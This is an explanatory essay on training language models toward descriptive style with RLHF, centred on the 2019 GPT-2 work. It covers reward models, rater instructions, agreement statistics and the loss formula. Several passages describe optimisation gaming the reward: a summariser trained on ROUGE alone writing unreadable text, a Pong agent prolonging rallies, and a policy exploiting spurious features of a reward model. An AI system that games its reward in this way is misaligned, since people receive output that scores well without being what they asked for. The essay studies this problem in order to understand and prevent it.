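# Steering language models toward descriptiveness and other qualities with reward models, and the limits of the method

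## What a learned reward is and why style calls for one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that people recognise when they read a text but cannot easily write down as a rule. People choose between texts, a second model learns to predict their choices and gives each text a score, and the language model then trains on that score. One of the first uses of RLHF on a language model concerned style. In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI wanted GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text it receives, to continue passages of fiction more vividly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they called this quality descriptiveness, meaning the quantity and vividness of physical detail.

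In one test excerpt, a character named Ailia asks whether it is safe to travel here and looks behind her to make sure nobody is following. Before the training, GPT-2 continued with "There were no signs of anyone" and a line of dialogue saying that it was safe enough. After the training, one continuation read, "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight. Her body was tense." The excerpt has no character named Kaya, but almost any reader would find the second continuation more descriptive.

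It is hard to write a rule that reliably makes the same choice. Counting adjectives works here, but only by two ("wide" and "tense") to one ("safe"), and it fails on other examples. Another continuation from the trained model, "His hands curled around her forearms, his fingers digging deep into her flesh", has no adjectives and gets its force from the verbs "curled" and "digging". Counting sensory words does no better. The untrained model also continued the Ailia excerpt with "It was hard to see that far", which has a verb of sight but gives the reader nothing to picture. If the word list were extended to include "eyes" and "moonlight", it would also count "keep my eyes open", which appears in a different continuation only as an idiom.

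*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) grades sensory detail on a five-step scale. A passage stays near the bottom if it mentions the senses only in passing and would change little without the sensory language. The top grade goes to passages that the writer has organised around sensory experience and described in sustained detail, and the grade below it allows for passages where the senses are central but the detail is not rich. A rater has to judge how much a passage depends on the senses and how fully it renders them, and counting sensory words is not enough to make either judgment.

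A cleverer formula might still agree with readers most of the time on ordinary prose. It would be less reliable as a training reward, because a model rewarded for adjectives can simply produce more of them. Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test with positive sentiment. They trained one model on the scores of a classifier that had learned to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones, and another on human choices between continuations. Raters preferred the second model's text in 77% of cases. The comparison somewhat favours that model, because the raters came from the same pool whose choices had trained it, but the samples also support the result. The model trained on the review classifier, for example, wrote "I love this whole room" after a scene in which Ailia rises as calmly as she can before a man named Gunnar.

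### Language models, policies and rewards

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-2 has 50,257 of them), and it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole text:

ρ(x₀ … xₙ₋₁) = ρ(x₀) · ρ(x₁ | x₀) · … · ρ(xₙ₋₁ | x₀ … xₙ₋₂)

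A program writes by sampling from the model, which means drawing one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Two runs on the same excerpt usually give different continuations, so a person can compare several and pick the best. In the 2019 task, the excerpt x was 32 to 64 tokens long and the continuation y was 24. Making the model more descriptive means moving probability from flat continuations to vivid ones.

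The base model, ρ, is the language model before that shift. Here it was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which Ziegler and colleagues had first trained further on a large collection of books. The policy, π, is the model under training, and it starts as a copy of the base model. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself toward those that earn more reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the setup is much simpler for text. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, but a continuation doesn't affect which excerpt comes next. The excerpt is the whole situation, the continuation counts as one action, and the episode ends with one score.

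That score is the reward, r(x, y), a single number for a continuation in its context. Training is meant to raise its average over many excerpts and many sampled continuations. A video game comes with a reward function, but nobody has one for descriptiveness, so we need a reward model, which learns from people's choices and can score any new continuation in their place.

Training also needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base model. KL divergence supplies one:

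KL(π, ρ) = E[ log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ], with y sampled from π

To compute the KL divergence, we divide the probability the policy gives each text it writes by the probability the base model gives that text, then average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 6 nats for descriptiveness. Since e⁶ is about 400, a typical continuation from the trained policy was about 400 times more probable under the policy than under the base model. Over 24 tokens, this comes to a quarter of a nat per token, or a rise of about 28% in the probability of a typical token.

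They limited the distance from the base model because they had asked raters to judge only style. Staying close to the base model kept the continuations coherent and on topic.

### The loop in four steps

1. Raters read an excerpt with four continuations sampled from the base model and choose the most descriptive.
2. The researchers fit a reward model to these comparisons, so that it gives the chosen continuation a higher score than the others.
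3. The policy writes new continuations, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring continuations more probable, less a charge for drifting from the base model (the KL penalty).
4. Raters compare continuations from the trained policy with continuations from the base model, and in 2019 they preferred the trained policy's for 86% of excerpts.

The second step is needed because no team of raters could read continuations at the speed of training. Training the descriptiveness policy took two million continuations, each of which needed a score, and raters supplied 5,000 comparisons, about one for every 400 continuations. The policy therefore trains on a prediction of what raters would say, and the prediction can be wrong.

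### Where the method came from

Before learned rewards, researchers applied reinforcement learning to text using formulas as rewards. BLEU scores a machine translation by the word sequences it shares with a human translation, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) argues for training on these scores directly, because the usual training teaches a generator to predict one word at a time, while the final test scores the whole text. Such formulas are also free to use and give a score instantly.

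Training on a metric raised scores but did not always improve the text. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning on BLEU raised BLEU scores but barely changed human judges' ratings of the translations. This is weak evidence against the metric. With eight models combined, the gain was only 0.81 points, and the judges saw just 500 examples, so they could have missed a real improvement.

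Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) give the clearer example in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained one summariser in the ordinary way, on human-written summaries, and another by reinforcement learning on ROUGE. Five people then rated each system's summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had produced each one.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
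|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The system with the best ROUGE score wrote by far the least readable summaries. One of them scored 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the ordinary system's summary of the same article, yet it ended in a string of stray words and full stops. The last row shows that ROUGE was a useful signal as long as ordinary training kept the language readable, and that the damage came from optimizing ROUGE alone.

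Studies of the metrics themselves help explain this. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) measures how closely automatic scores correlate with human ratings, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. For one set of ratings, the best metric reached only 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the system and dataset. The highest positive correlation the paper notes is between informativeness ratings and word count, and it drops to 0.18 or less on other datasets. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) collects similar findings from image captioning, question answering and dialogue.

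Formulas like BLEU and ROUGE work even less well for style, because they need a reference text to compare against. For an excerpt from a novel, the only reference is the novel's next sentence, which may not be descriptive, and a vivid alternative would share few words with it.

Learned rewards also come from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can neither demonstrate it nor write a reward for it. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers while training the system to maximise the reward it predicted. Their best-known result is a simulated hopping robot that learned to do backflips from 900 such questions, in under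 an hour of human time. They also tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the system and used only to check the outcome. On the simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the system matched or beat ordinary training in some games but never got past the first level in Qbert. Descriptiveness has no known true reward, so training for it can't be checked this way.

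As early as 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. A system playing Pong, for example, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

Ziegler and colleagues applied this method to a large pretrained language model. Lambert calls their paper the earliest work of its kind on language models and traces much of the field's standard vocabulary to it, though the paper itself cites previous experiments that used human evaluations as rewards in translation and dialogue. Its contribution was to combine such rewards with pretraining. GPT-2 could already sometimes produce vivid sentences, so the comparisons only had to teach it which of its possible continuations people wanted. That probably helps explain why 5,000 comparisons were enough.

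### What the 2019 authors wanted

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train models toward goals that only human judgment defines, not to produce vivid fiction. They were interested in tasks where good examples are scarce and formulas are poor substitutes for what people want. They argued, on practical grounds, that reinforcement learning can correct the mistakes a model makes when writing on its own, which imitation alone cannot do. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and they cited the ROUGE result as a reason to get that reward from people.

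The longer-term motive was safety. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that announced the work, describes the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans". Robots and Atari games could not test this, because people express complicated values mostly in language. A reward learned from judgments about text could make a criterion such as "don't lie" part of the training. OpenAI also had two other proposals in mind. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and in amplification, people use AI assistants to help them supervise tasks that are too hard to supervise alone. Both require models that can learn from human judgments of natural language, and continuing a story vividly was a small and fairly easy test of that ability.

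OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, and many other developers adopted it for their assistants. According to Lambert, the method is now largely responsible for style and hard-to-quantify preferences, within a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

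## Asking raters which text is more descriptive

For each comparison, Ziegler and colleagues told the rater to choose "the most vividly descriptive continuation". They asked raters to judge both the quantity and the vividness of the physical details, and not to count details about abstract facts. The best continuations were those that give a strong sense of how the scene looks, sounds or smells.

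The restriction to physical details separates description from information. "The inn had changed hands twice since the war" is specific, but it gives the reader nothing to see or hear, so a rater should ignore it, whereas "The inn smelled of wet wool" counts. The other two points leave more room for disagreement. They don't settle whether four plain details count for more than one striking detail, so two careful raters could choose differently. They also leave out touch and taste. Most raters would probably still count fingers digging into flesh as a physical detail, but they would have to decide that for themselves.

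Later rubrics close some of these gaps. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) grades imagery in stories from 0 to 3, names all five senses and describes each grade. It puts vividness ahead of quantity, so a story that names many rooms, faces and kinds of weather without describing them vividly still gets a 1. The top grade requires precise detail that the writer seems to have chosen deliberately. *Composition and Deformance* (2023) asks raters to score from 1 to 7 how quickly and easily a word or sentence brings an image, sound or other sensory experience to mind. This question is about the reader's response, so it doesn't require a definition of a detail, but the answer depends more on each reader's imagination.

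### What the instructions left out

The 2019 instructions do not require raters to judge whether a continuation makes sense, follows from the excerpt or overdoes the detail. A rater who follows them should choose the sentence about Kaya crouching in the moonlight, even though she does not belong in the scene. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The comparisons therefore did little to train the reward model to give a lower score to a vivid sentence that belongs in another story, unless raters considered coherence and topic unprompted.

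The instructions for the sentiment task, in which raters chose the happiest continuation, told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative. The descriptiveness instructions had no such rule, so a rater could favor a graphic description of a wound for being vivid and physical.

Restraint matters more as texts get longer. For *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026), three experienced writers compared 30 pairs of stories, one from a system designed to enrich characterisation and one from a baseline. They found the system's characters richer in 84.4% of their judgments but preferred its stories overall in only 73.3%. In comments that explain the gap, they said that the baseline stories had better pacing and that the richer ones sometimes felt "bogged down by overwriting". A reward model trained only on which characters are richer would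 miss these problems. The continuations in 2019 were only 24 tokens long, which left little room for overwriting, so the omission probably did little harm.

The rubric in *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, gives up to 20 points for a concrete world and sensory grounding. It requires sensory details to fit the scene and penalises those that "float free" of it. Adding a similar line to the 2019 instructions would be easy, but raters would then have to weigh relevance against vividness, which would give them another reason to disagree.

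### What the raters saw

Ziegler and colleagues took excerpts that began and ended at a full stop from BookCorpus, the book collection they had also used for the base model. They sampled continuations for each excerpt, discarded any without a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and cut the others at that full stop. They called this a crude way to find the end of a sentence, but it made the texts more natural to judge. It also kept the texts similar in length, which is useful when the instructions reward quantity, because a longer text has room for more details.

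Much of a rater's work is reading the excerpt, so each reading yields more information if the rater compares four continuations instead of two. The choice shows which continuation the rater found most descriptive, but not how the other three rank or how descriptive the winner is on its own. If all four are flat lines of dialogue, the rater still has to choose one as the most descriptive.

Raters also learned from examples that the researchers had labelled (one part of the paper gives about 50, another about 100). Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that the written instructions therefore did not completely define the task. Anyone who reused the instructions without the examples would be giving raters a slightly different task.

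### Why choices and not scores

An earlier version of the 2019 experiment asked raters to score each text from 1 to 10. In principle a score carries more information than a choice, because it also shows how far apart two texts are. In practice Ziegler and colleagues ran into several problems:

- Good raters used the scale differently. One might give three texts 4, 5 and 7 where another gave them 6, 8 and 9. Their order is the same, but the researchers had to rescale the numbers before combining them.
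- Scores bunched around a few values, such as 7 and 8. A careless rater who always answered 7 or 8 could then look reliable and get past the quality checks.
- Scores drifted during training. As the policy improved, raters adjusted to the new texts, so a 7 late in training did not mean what it had meant at the start.

Asking raters to choose among four texts avoids the first two problems and reduces the third, because they compare the texts only with each other. It also loses little information. On synthetic tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful as absolute scores.

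Two studies of stories give a rough sense of how much raters agree when they score texts and when they choose between them. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 100 responses on qualities such as craft and originality. They gave exactly the same score only 30% to 39% of the time, and their agreement was 0.04 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), raters chose the better of two stories, and each pair of raters agreed on 76.8% to 84.8% of the choices, where guessing would give about 50%. The studies are not a clean test of the two formats, because many of the choices in the second may have been easy. It compared a specially trained model with its untrained baseline.

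Average scores can still be useful when raters agree only weakly on individual scores. In the study of incremental instructions, the average craft score was clearly higher when the model received its instructions all at once (3.56) than when it received them piece by piece (3.10).

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) finds that comparing texts directly magnifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. It can also produce circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The paper tested AI evaluators, so its results may not fully apply to people. Sensitivity to style is partly useful for judging descriptiveness, but it could still lead a rater to choose a more polished sentence over one with more physical detail.

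*Beyond Correctness* (2025), which tests how well AI systems predict preferences between pieces of creative writing, combines the two formats. Raters scored each text from 0 to 3 using written descriptions of each grade. The researchers then paired the texts and kept a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were similar. This filtering makes the comparisons cleaner but removes the close ones. Close comparisons mattered in 2019 because the reward model had to rank four texts sampled from the same model, which are often alike.

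### How often raters agree

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five different raters. Two authors later answered 100 of these questions for each of two tasks, sentiment and summarising Reddit posts. The table shows how often two people chose the same one of four texts.

| Who answered | Sentiment | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
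| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The researchers did not measure agreement on descriptiveness. Agreement on sentiment is the closer guide, because that task used the same kind of excerpt and the same four-way choice. Agreement on descriptiveness may have been higher, since physical details are easier to point to than a mood. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters, but its table gives those figures for pairs of raters. The table is probably right, since it lists every pairing with a margin of error.

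An agreement rate of 38% allows for a fairly strong shared preference. If 56% of raters favour one continuation for every excerpt and the rest split evenly among the other three, two raters will agree 38% of the time. On the same assumption, the authors' 62% agreement would require about 78% to favour one continuation. A reward model can learn from a 56% majority across thousands of excerpts, although any single choice is weak evidence. The authors' higher agreement also suggests that part of the raters' disagreement came from how they understood or performed the task. Some disagreement remained even between two people who had designed the task.

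### Whose judgment to collect

The choice of raters can change which text is preferred, as well as how noisy the ratings are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers trained in university creative writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of excerpts imitating a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model. They chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style, without knowing which one the AI wrote.

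The trained readers agreed with each other moderately well, with a κ of 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The general readers reached only 0.10 and 0.08. (By the same correction for chance, the 2019 raters' 38% comes to about 0.17 and the authors' 62% to about 0.49.) The general readers still showed preferences despite their low agreement. When the AI models worked from a prompt alone, general readers leaned toward the AI text on quality, while the trained readers preferred the human text about eightfold. After the models were trained further on the imitated author's books, both groups preferred the AI text, the general readers by a wider margin.

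A reward model trained on one of these groups' ratings would therefore push a policy in a different direction from one trained on the other's. Pooling the ratings might produce a taste that neither group holds. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) treats each reader's verdict as a weighted sum of features of the text, with different weights for different readers. On this view, the developer has to decide whose weights the reward should copy before collecting any data. Trained writers are not automatically the right choice for vivid fiction meant for a general audience, even though they agree with each other more.

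Disagreement can also come from the wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) distinguishes real differences of taste from cases where raters interpret the same criterion differently and cases where a rater has no stable preference. One rater may take "vividly descriptive" to mean many details and another to mean a single strong image. Both would answer consistently, so repeating the question would not expose the problem. Researchers can address this by rewriting the instruction or asking raters how they understood it. To detect unstable preferences, they can show the same rater an item again in a later session, or in different words, and check whether the answer changes.

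Their own evidence comes from judgments about values and harm. In one analysis, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They acknowledge that comparing two concrete texts is sometimes a more direct task, so the effect on style may be smaller.

Raters' explanations can show which kind of disagreement is present. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared stories and gave written reasons for some of their choices. They often disagreed because they were looking for different things in the stories, but they converged when one story was clearly better. The paper recommends recording how preferences are distributed, because when agreement is near chance, a majority vote is a "fragile artifact" of the people asked. For a descriptiveness project, this means keeping every rater's answer and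 collecting short reasons for at least a sample.

### Checking the raters

Scale AI, the labelling company that supplied the 2019 raters, first taught the task to a small group it trusted. It then took questions on which several members of this group agreed and mixed them with the real questions it sent to freelancers. It used these benchmark questions to estimate each freelancer's reliability, and dropped those who did badly. Freelancers could not tell the benchmark questions from the real ones, because all the texts came from the base model.

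Checking raters against benchmark questions has two limits. Questions on which several people agree tend to be easy, so the benchmark detects inattention better than poor judgment on close calls. And once raters began judging text from the changing policy, they could in principle recognise the benchmark questions, which still used text from the base model. The need for fast judgments made the second problem worse. In some of the 2019 experiments, OpenAI collected judgments while the policy was training and typically needed them back within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's answers could already have been used to train the reward model. On summaries, the researchers failed to catch raters who rewarded copying.

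More recent studies put more effort into preparing raters and documenting exclusions. For *Beyond Correctness*, eleven raters passed a test of their ability to critique writing, then had eight hours of training that included practising on 50 agreed examples and discussing their disagreements. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which concerns how well documents answer questions, three people judged each item and a separate team handled quality control. That team could exclude a rater for failed attention checks or low agreement with others, but not for reasons connected to the measures under test. It excluded one person. When the researchers restored that person's 14 reviews as a check, the main result moved from 72.4% to 72.3%.

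Excluding raters for low agreement is riskier when they are judging style, because it can remove people with minority tastes along with careless ones. A rater who disagrees with others but makes the same choices a week later is probably not careless. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) finds that raters who re-read parts of the texts agreed more with others, while long, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement. These are correlations, but looping paths could help identify hard comparisons that need more raters.

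Ziegler and colleagues suggested changing the question when a task is ambiguous. In their example, each of four candidate summaries may have a different fault. Instead of choosing the best summary, a rater could describe what is wrong with one or suggest a correction. Two raters may disagree about which fault is worst but still agree that both are real, which makes their work easier to check.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, applied a version of this to writing quality. They trained on a thousand pairs, each made up of an AI-written paragraph and a professional writer's edit of it, and treated the edit as the better text. The two texts in a pair differ only where the writer saw a reason to change something, so the comparison is more focused than one between two unrelated samples. For descriptiveness, the writer would need a specific request, such as making the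 scene easier to picture. General editing could make the text less descriptive, since purple prose and unnecessary exposition are common faults in AI writing.

### How many comparisons style needs

In 2019, policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons did about equally well. In a direct test on descriptiveness, raters preferred the policy trained on 20,000 comparisons to the one trained on 5,000 for 53% of 1,024 excerpts. That difference is barely larger than chance would produce, and small for four times the data.

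The policy trained on 2,500 comparisons did poorly on descriptiveness, although 2,500 were enough for sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the failure to randomness in the reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but they did not report repeated runs with the same data, and they omitted error bars because they had no estimate of how much training runs vary. The smallest number of comparisons shown to work for descriptiveness is 5,000, but the true minimum could be lower.

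In one experiment, the researchers simulated a rater with a sentiment classifier that always picked the text it scored highest, then trained a smaller GPT-2 on its choices. It took 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's scores. So 5,000 comparisons can be enough for people to clearly prefer the result, but not enough for the model to learn everything the rater responds to.

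The figure of 5,000 also understates the work. Each comparison required a rater to read four continuations, 20,000 in all. The 5,000 excludes the benchmark questions and the answers of raters whom Scale dropped. Ziegler and colleagues said that in a short training run, these extra labels could easily outnumber the ones they used.

### Preference labels written by AI

A language model can make these choices much more cheaply than people can, but models not trained for the task often disagree with people about style. *Beyond Correctness* tested 14 such models on pairs of creative texts matched for correctness and length. They agreed with the human preference 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best reached 68.7% on English texts. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also found that untrained AI judges performed close to chance on writing quality, especially when a person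 wrote one text and a model wrote the other.

These were models from 2025 or earlier, and they judged overall quality. Whether a sentence contains physical details is a narrower question, and AI labels may do better on it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect support. It tested how well one model could recover another's criterion from the labels the other gave. The model did best on criteria that depend on local patterns in a text and had more difficulty with those that depend on the structure of a whole story. Descriptiveness in a 24-token continuation is fairly local. A developer could check AI labels cheaply by having people and a model label the same few hundred comparisons.

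AI labels also need safeguards against biases that can look like preferences. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that models tended to choose whichever text was shown second. Their agreement with people rose from 63.03% to 69.30% when the human-preferred text was moved from first to second. Randomizing the order would turn this bias into noise. Asking about every pair in both orders and discarding the pairs where the answer changes would remove much of the bias, but would take twice as many queries.

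Who wrote a text can also bias judgments of it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people rated human and AI stories much the same, but an AI judge systematically favoured the AI stories, even without information about their source. By contrast, Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that both people and AI models rated literary passages more favourably when told that a person had written them, and the effect was stronger in the models. If a comparison set mixes human and AI writing, hiding the source is therefore necessary but does not remove the AI judge's preference for AI text. Drawing all the texts from one model, as in 2019, avoids the problem.

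Combining human and AI labelling currently looks better than using AI labels alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several ways of labelling by how well they reproduce trusted human labels, separating objective pairs from subjective ones. AI labels improved when people guided the labelling, and again when the model also received relevant examples retrieved for each case. That combination agreed with the trusted labels more often than separate human labelling did. For descriptiveness, people would still write the instructions and label a core set, and the model would extend their judgments to more text. Even with written protocols, the Skywork team kept finding pairs that trained raters could not confidently rank.

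## Training the reward model and testing what it has learned

After collecting the comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues needed a model that could read an excerpt and a continuation and return one number. They built it from the base model in four steps:

1. They copied the base model, so that the reward model started with everything GPT-2 had already learned about language.
2. They replaced the output layer. This version of GPT-2 turns a text into a list of 1,280 numbers, which it normally converts into a probability for each possible next token. The new layer multiplies each of the 1,280 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and the total is the score. The weights start out random, so the first scores mean nothing.
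3. They fitted the whole network to the raters' choices, raising the score of the chosen continuation relative to the other three.
4. They normalised the scores, so that continuations from the base model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Researchers call the result a scalar reward model, because its output is a single number.

The researchers trained the reward model on each comparison once, in batches of eight, which makes about 625 updates for 5,000 comparisons. They stopped after one pass because a network of this size can memorise a small dataset. Because raters often disagree, a second pass would partly teach the model which rater happened to answer which question.

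Ziegler and colleagues used separate networks for the reward model and the policy, although both start as copies of the base model. They tried several times to train a single network with two outputs, but could not make it work. Sharing a network would have saved computation, and they hoped joint training would keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. However, the policy trained on two million continuations, while the reward model had at most 60,000 comparisons, even in the summarisation experiments. To keep the shared network good at both tasks, they would have had to repeat the comparisons many times, and the network would have overfitted to them.

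### The loss

To fit the scores, we need a measure of how badly they predict the raters' choices. The scores first become probabilities: we take the exponential of each score and divide it by the sum of all four exponentials, an operation called softmax. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the continuation that the rater chose, averaged over all comparisons:

loss(r) = −E[ log( exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ) ]

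Here y_b is the chosen continuation, and the sum runs over all four continuations. The 2019 paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would push the probability of the chosen continuation toward zero, so anyone implementing the method from the paper has to add the sign.

Suppose the reward model gives four continuations the scores below, and the rater chose A.

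| Continuation | Score | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.518 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.172 |
| D | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.077 |

The probability of A is about 0.52, and the loss is 0.66. A model that scored all four equally would assign each a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. If the rater had chosen D, the loss would have been 2.56. Each update raises the chosen continuation's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability (here 0.48) and lowers each of the other scores in proportion to that continuation's probability. An unexpected choice therefore changes the model more than an expected one, so a careless click on a flat continuation can undo the effect of a careful answer.

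The loss can't fall to zero on new comparisons when raters disagree. In the earlier example, 56% of raters favour one continuation and the rest split evenly among the other three. A perfect reward model would assign the favourite a probability of 0.56, and its average loss would be 1.17. Its top-scoring text would match a given rater's choice only 56% of the time. An accuracy of 50% would therefore be a good result, since it is close to that maximum and twice the 25% expected from random guessing.

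With only two texts, the formula becomes simpler:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. In the example above, A scores 0.8 higher than B, which gives A a 69% chance of winning. Most reward models now use this version because most preference datasets consist of pairs. *CREward* (2025), which applies it to creativity in images, includes the minus sign in the loss and leaves out ties.

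Softmax also assumes that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever C and D are, but raters may not behave this way. If three continuations are equally vivid but two are nearly identical, softmax predicts that each will get a third of the votes. Many raters would treat the near-duplicates as one option and choose the distinct continuation about half the time. Samples from a single language model are often alike, so some comparisons probably break this assumption.

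### Normalising the scores

Suppose that, over many continuations from the base model, the raw scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the four scores in the table into 1.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.9. The order stays the same, but applying softmax to the new scores no longer gives the fitted probabilities, and A would get 0.75 instead of 0.52. This doesn't matter, because from here on the scores are used only as rewards.

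The researchers normalised the scores to keep their scale constant. Without this, a KL penalty of a given size would constrain training less with a reward model whose scores were widely spread than with one whose scores were close together. The fixed scale also helps when people set rewards by hand. For example, a continuation with no full stop in the required place received −1 during training, which is one standard deviation below the base model's average.

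### What the choices leave undetermined

Adding 10 to all four scores in the table multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The same is true of adding any amount that depends only on the excerpt. No rater compared continuations of a storm at sea with continuations of a phone call, so the comparisons don't show which are more descriptive. Normalising fixes the average score over all excerpts, but not the average for each excerpt.

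This is mostly harmless because the policy only has to choose among continuations of the same excerpt. It can matter when learned scores are compared with a fixed score, such as the −1 given to a continuation without the required full stop. If every well-formed continuation of some excerpt scored about −2, the policy would earn more by omitting the full stop. A higher score on one excerpt than on another is also not evidence that the text is more vivid.

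The gap between two scores reflects how reliably raters prefer one text, which may have little to do with how much more descriptive that text is. When 56% of raters favour one continuation and the rest split evenly among the others, the best-fitting gap is 1.34; when 78% favour it, the gap is 2.36. If every rater agreed, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, even if the winner had only one more physical detail than the others. Training a policy on these scores therefore rewards the kinds of detail that raters agree about more than the kinds they disagree about.

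A more serious problem is that the choices may not distinguish the quality from other features that occur with it. Suppose that in every comparison the most descriptive continuation also mentions a part of a character's body, and the others don't. A reward model that scores physical detail and one that scores body parts would then fit the data equally well. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger network would separate them. The two models would differ only on texts that have one feature without the other, and training will lead the policy to produce such texts if they score well.

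The 2019 samples show why this is hard to rule out by reading results. The paper prints three continuations of the Ailia excerpt from the trained policy. One describes Kaya's wide eyes and tense body, another a hand reaching for a sword strapped to a back, and the third a nose "wrinkled in disapproval". All three mention a character's body, and none mentions a sound or a smell, although the instructions asked for both. Three samples are too few to support a conclusion, and a tense scene about two travellers invites this kind of detail anyway. The samples are consistent with a reward model that has learned descriptiveness, but also with one that has learned to reward mentions of bodies. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to write texts that have one feature without the other and compare the reward model's scores.

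### A ready-made substitute

Collecting comparisons is slow, so using an existing scorer would save time. Ziegler and colleagues tested this idea for sentiment with the Amazon review classifier described earlier, a small network with 6 layers against GPT-2's 36. The reward was the log odds that a text was a favourable review, so a text to which the classifier assigned a 90% probability scored about 2.2. For each of 1,024 excerpts, three raters compared two continuations from the policy trained on this reward with two from the policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons. The majority verdicts gave the policy trained on human comparisons its 77% win rate.

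The weakness was more likely in what the classifier measured than in the reinforcement learning, which did raise the classifier's score in a separate test with a smaller GPT-2. The classifier had learned from product reviews but had to score fiction. It detected satisfied customers, while the raters' instructions concerned the moods of the characters and the narrator. It had no equivalent of their rule against offensive content, and it was much smaller than the reward model it was compared with. Any of these differences could account for part of the 77%, but the experiment can't show which ones did.

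The researchers did not run this test for descriptiveness, for which no equally obvious classifier was available. The sentiment result is still a reason to check any existing scorer against a few hundred human comparisons before training on it.

### How well existing reward models judge writing

Developers can now download reward models that learned from much more varied data than Amazon reviews. *Beyond Correctness* tests whether these models recognise good writing. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres, from fiction and poetry to functional documents such as product manuals. An automatic filter first removed about 15% of the texts because they had serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the request. The creators describe the remaining pairs as matched for correctness and length, so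 the better text should differ from the worse only in creativity, style and emotional effect.

In the January 2026 version, four scalar reward models average 52.7% accuracy at choosing the text that people preferred, barely better than guessing. The prompted language models mentioned earlier average 53.9%. A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, reaches 81.8%. The paper concludes that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning. Because reward models reach 95% on the objective parts of another benchmark, the paper also infers that they have mostly learned to detect errors.

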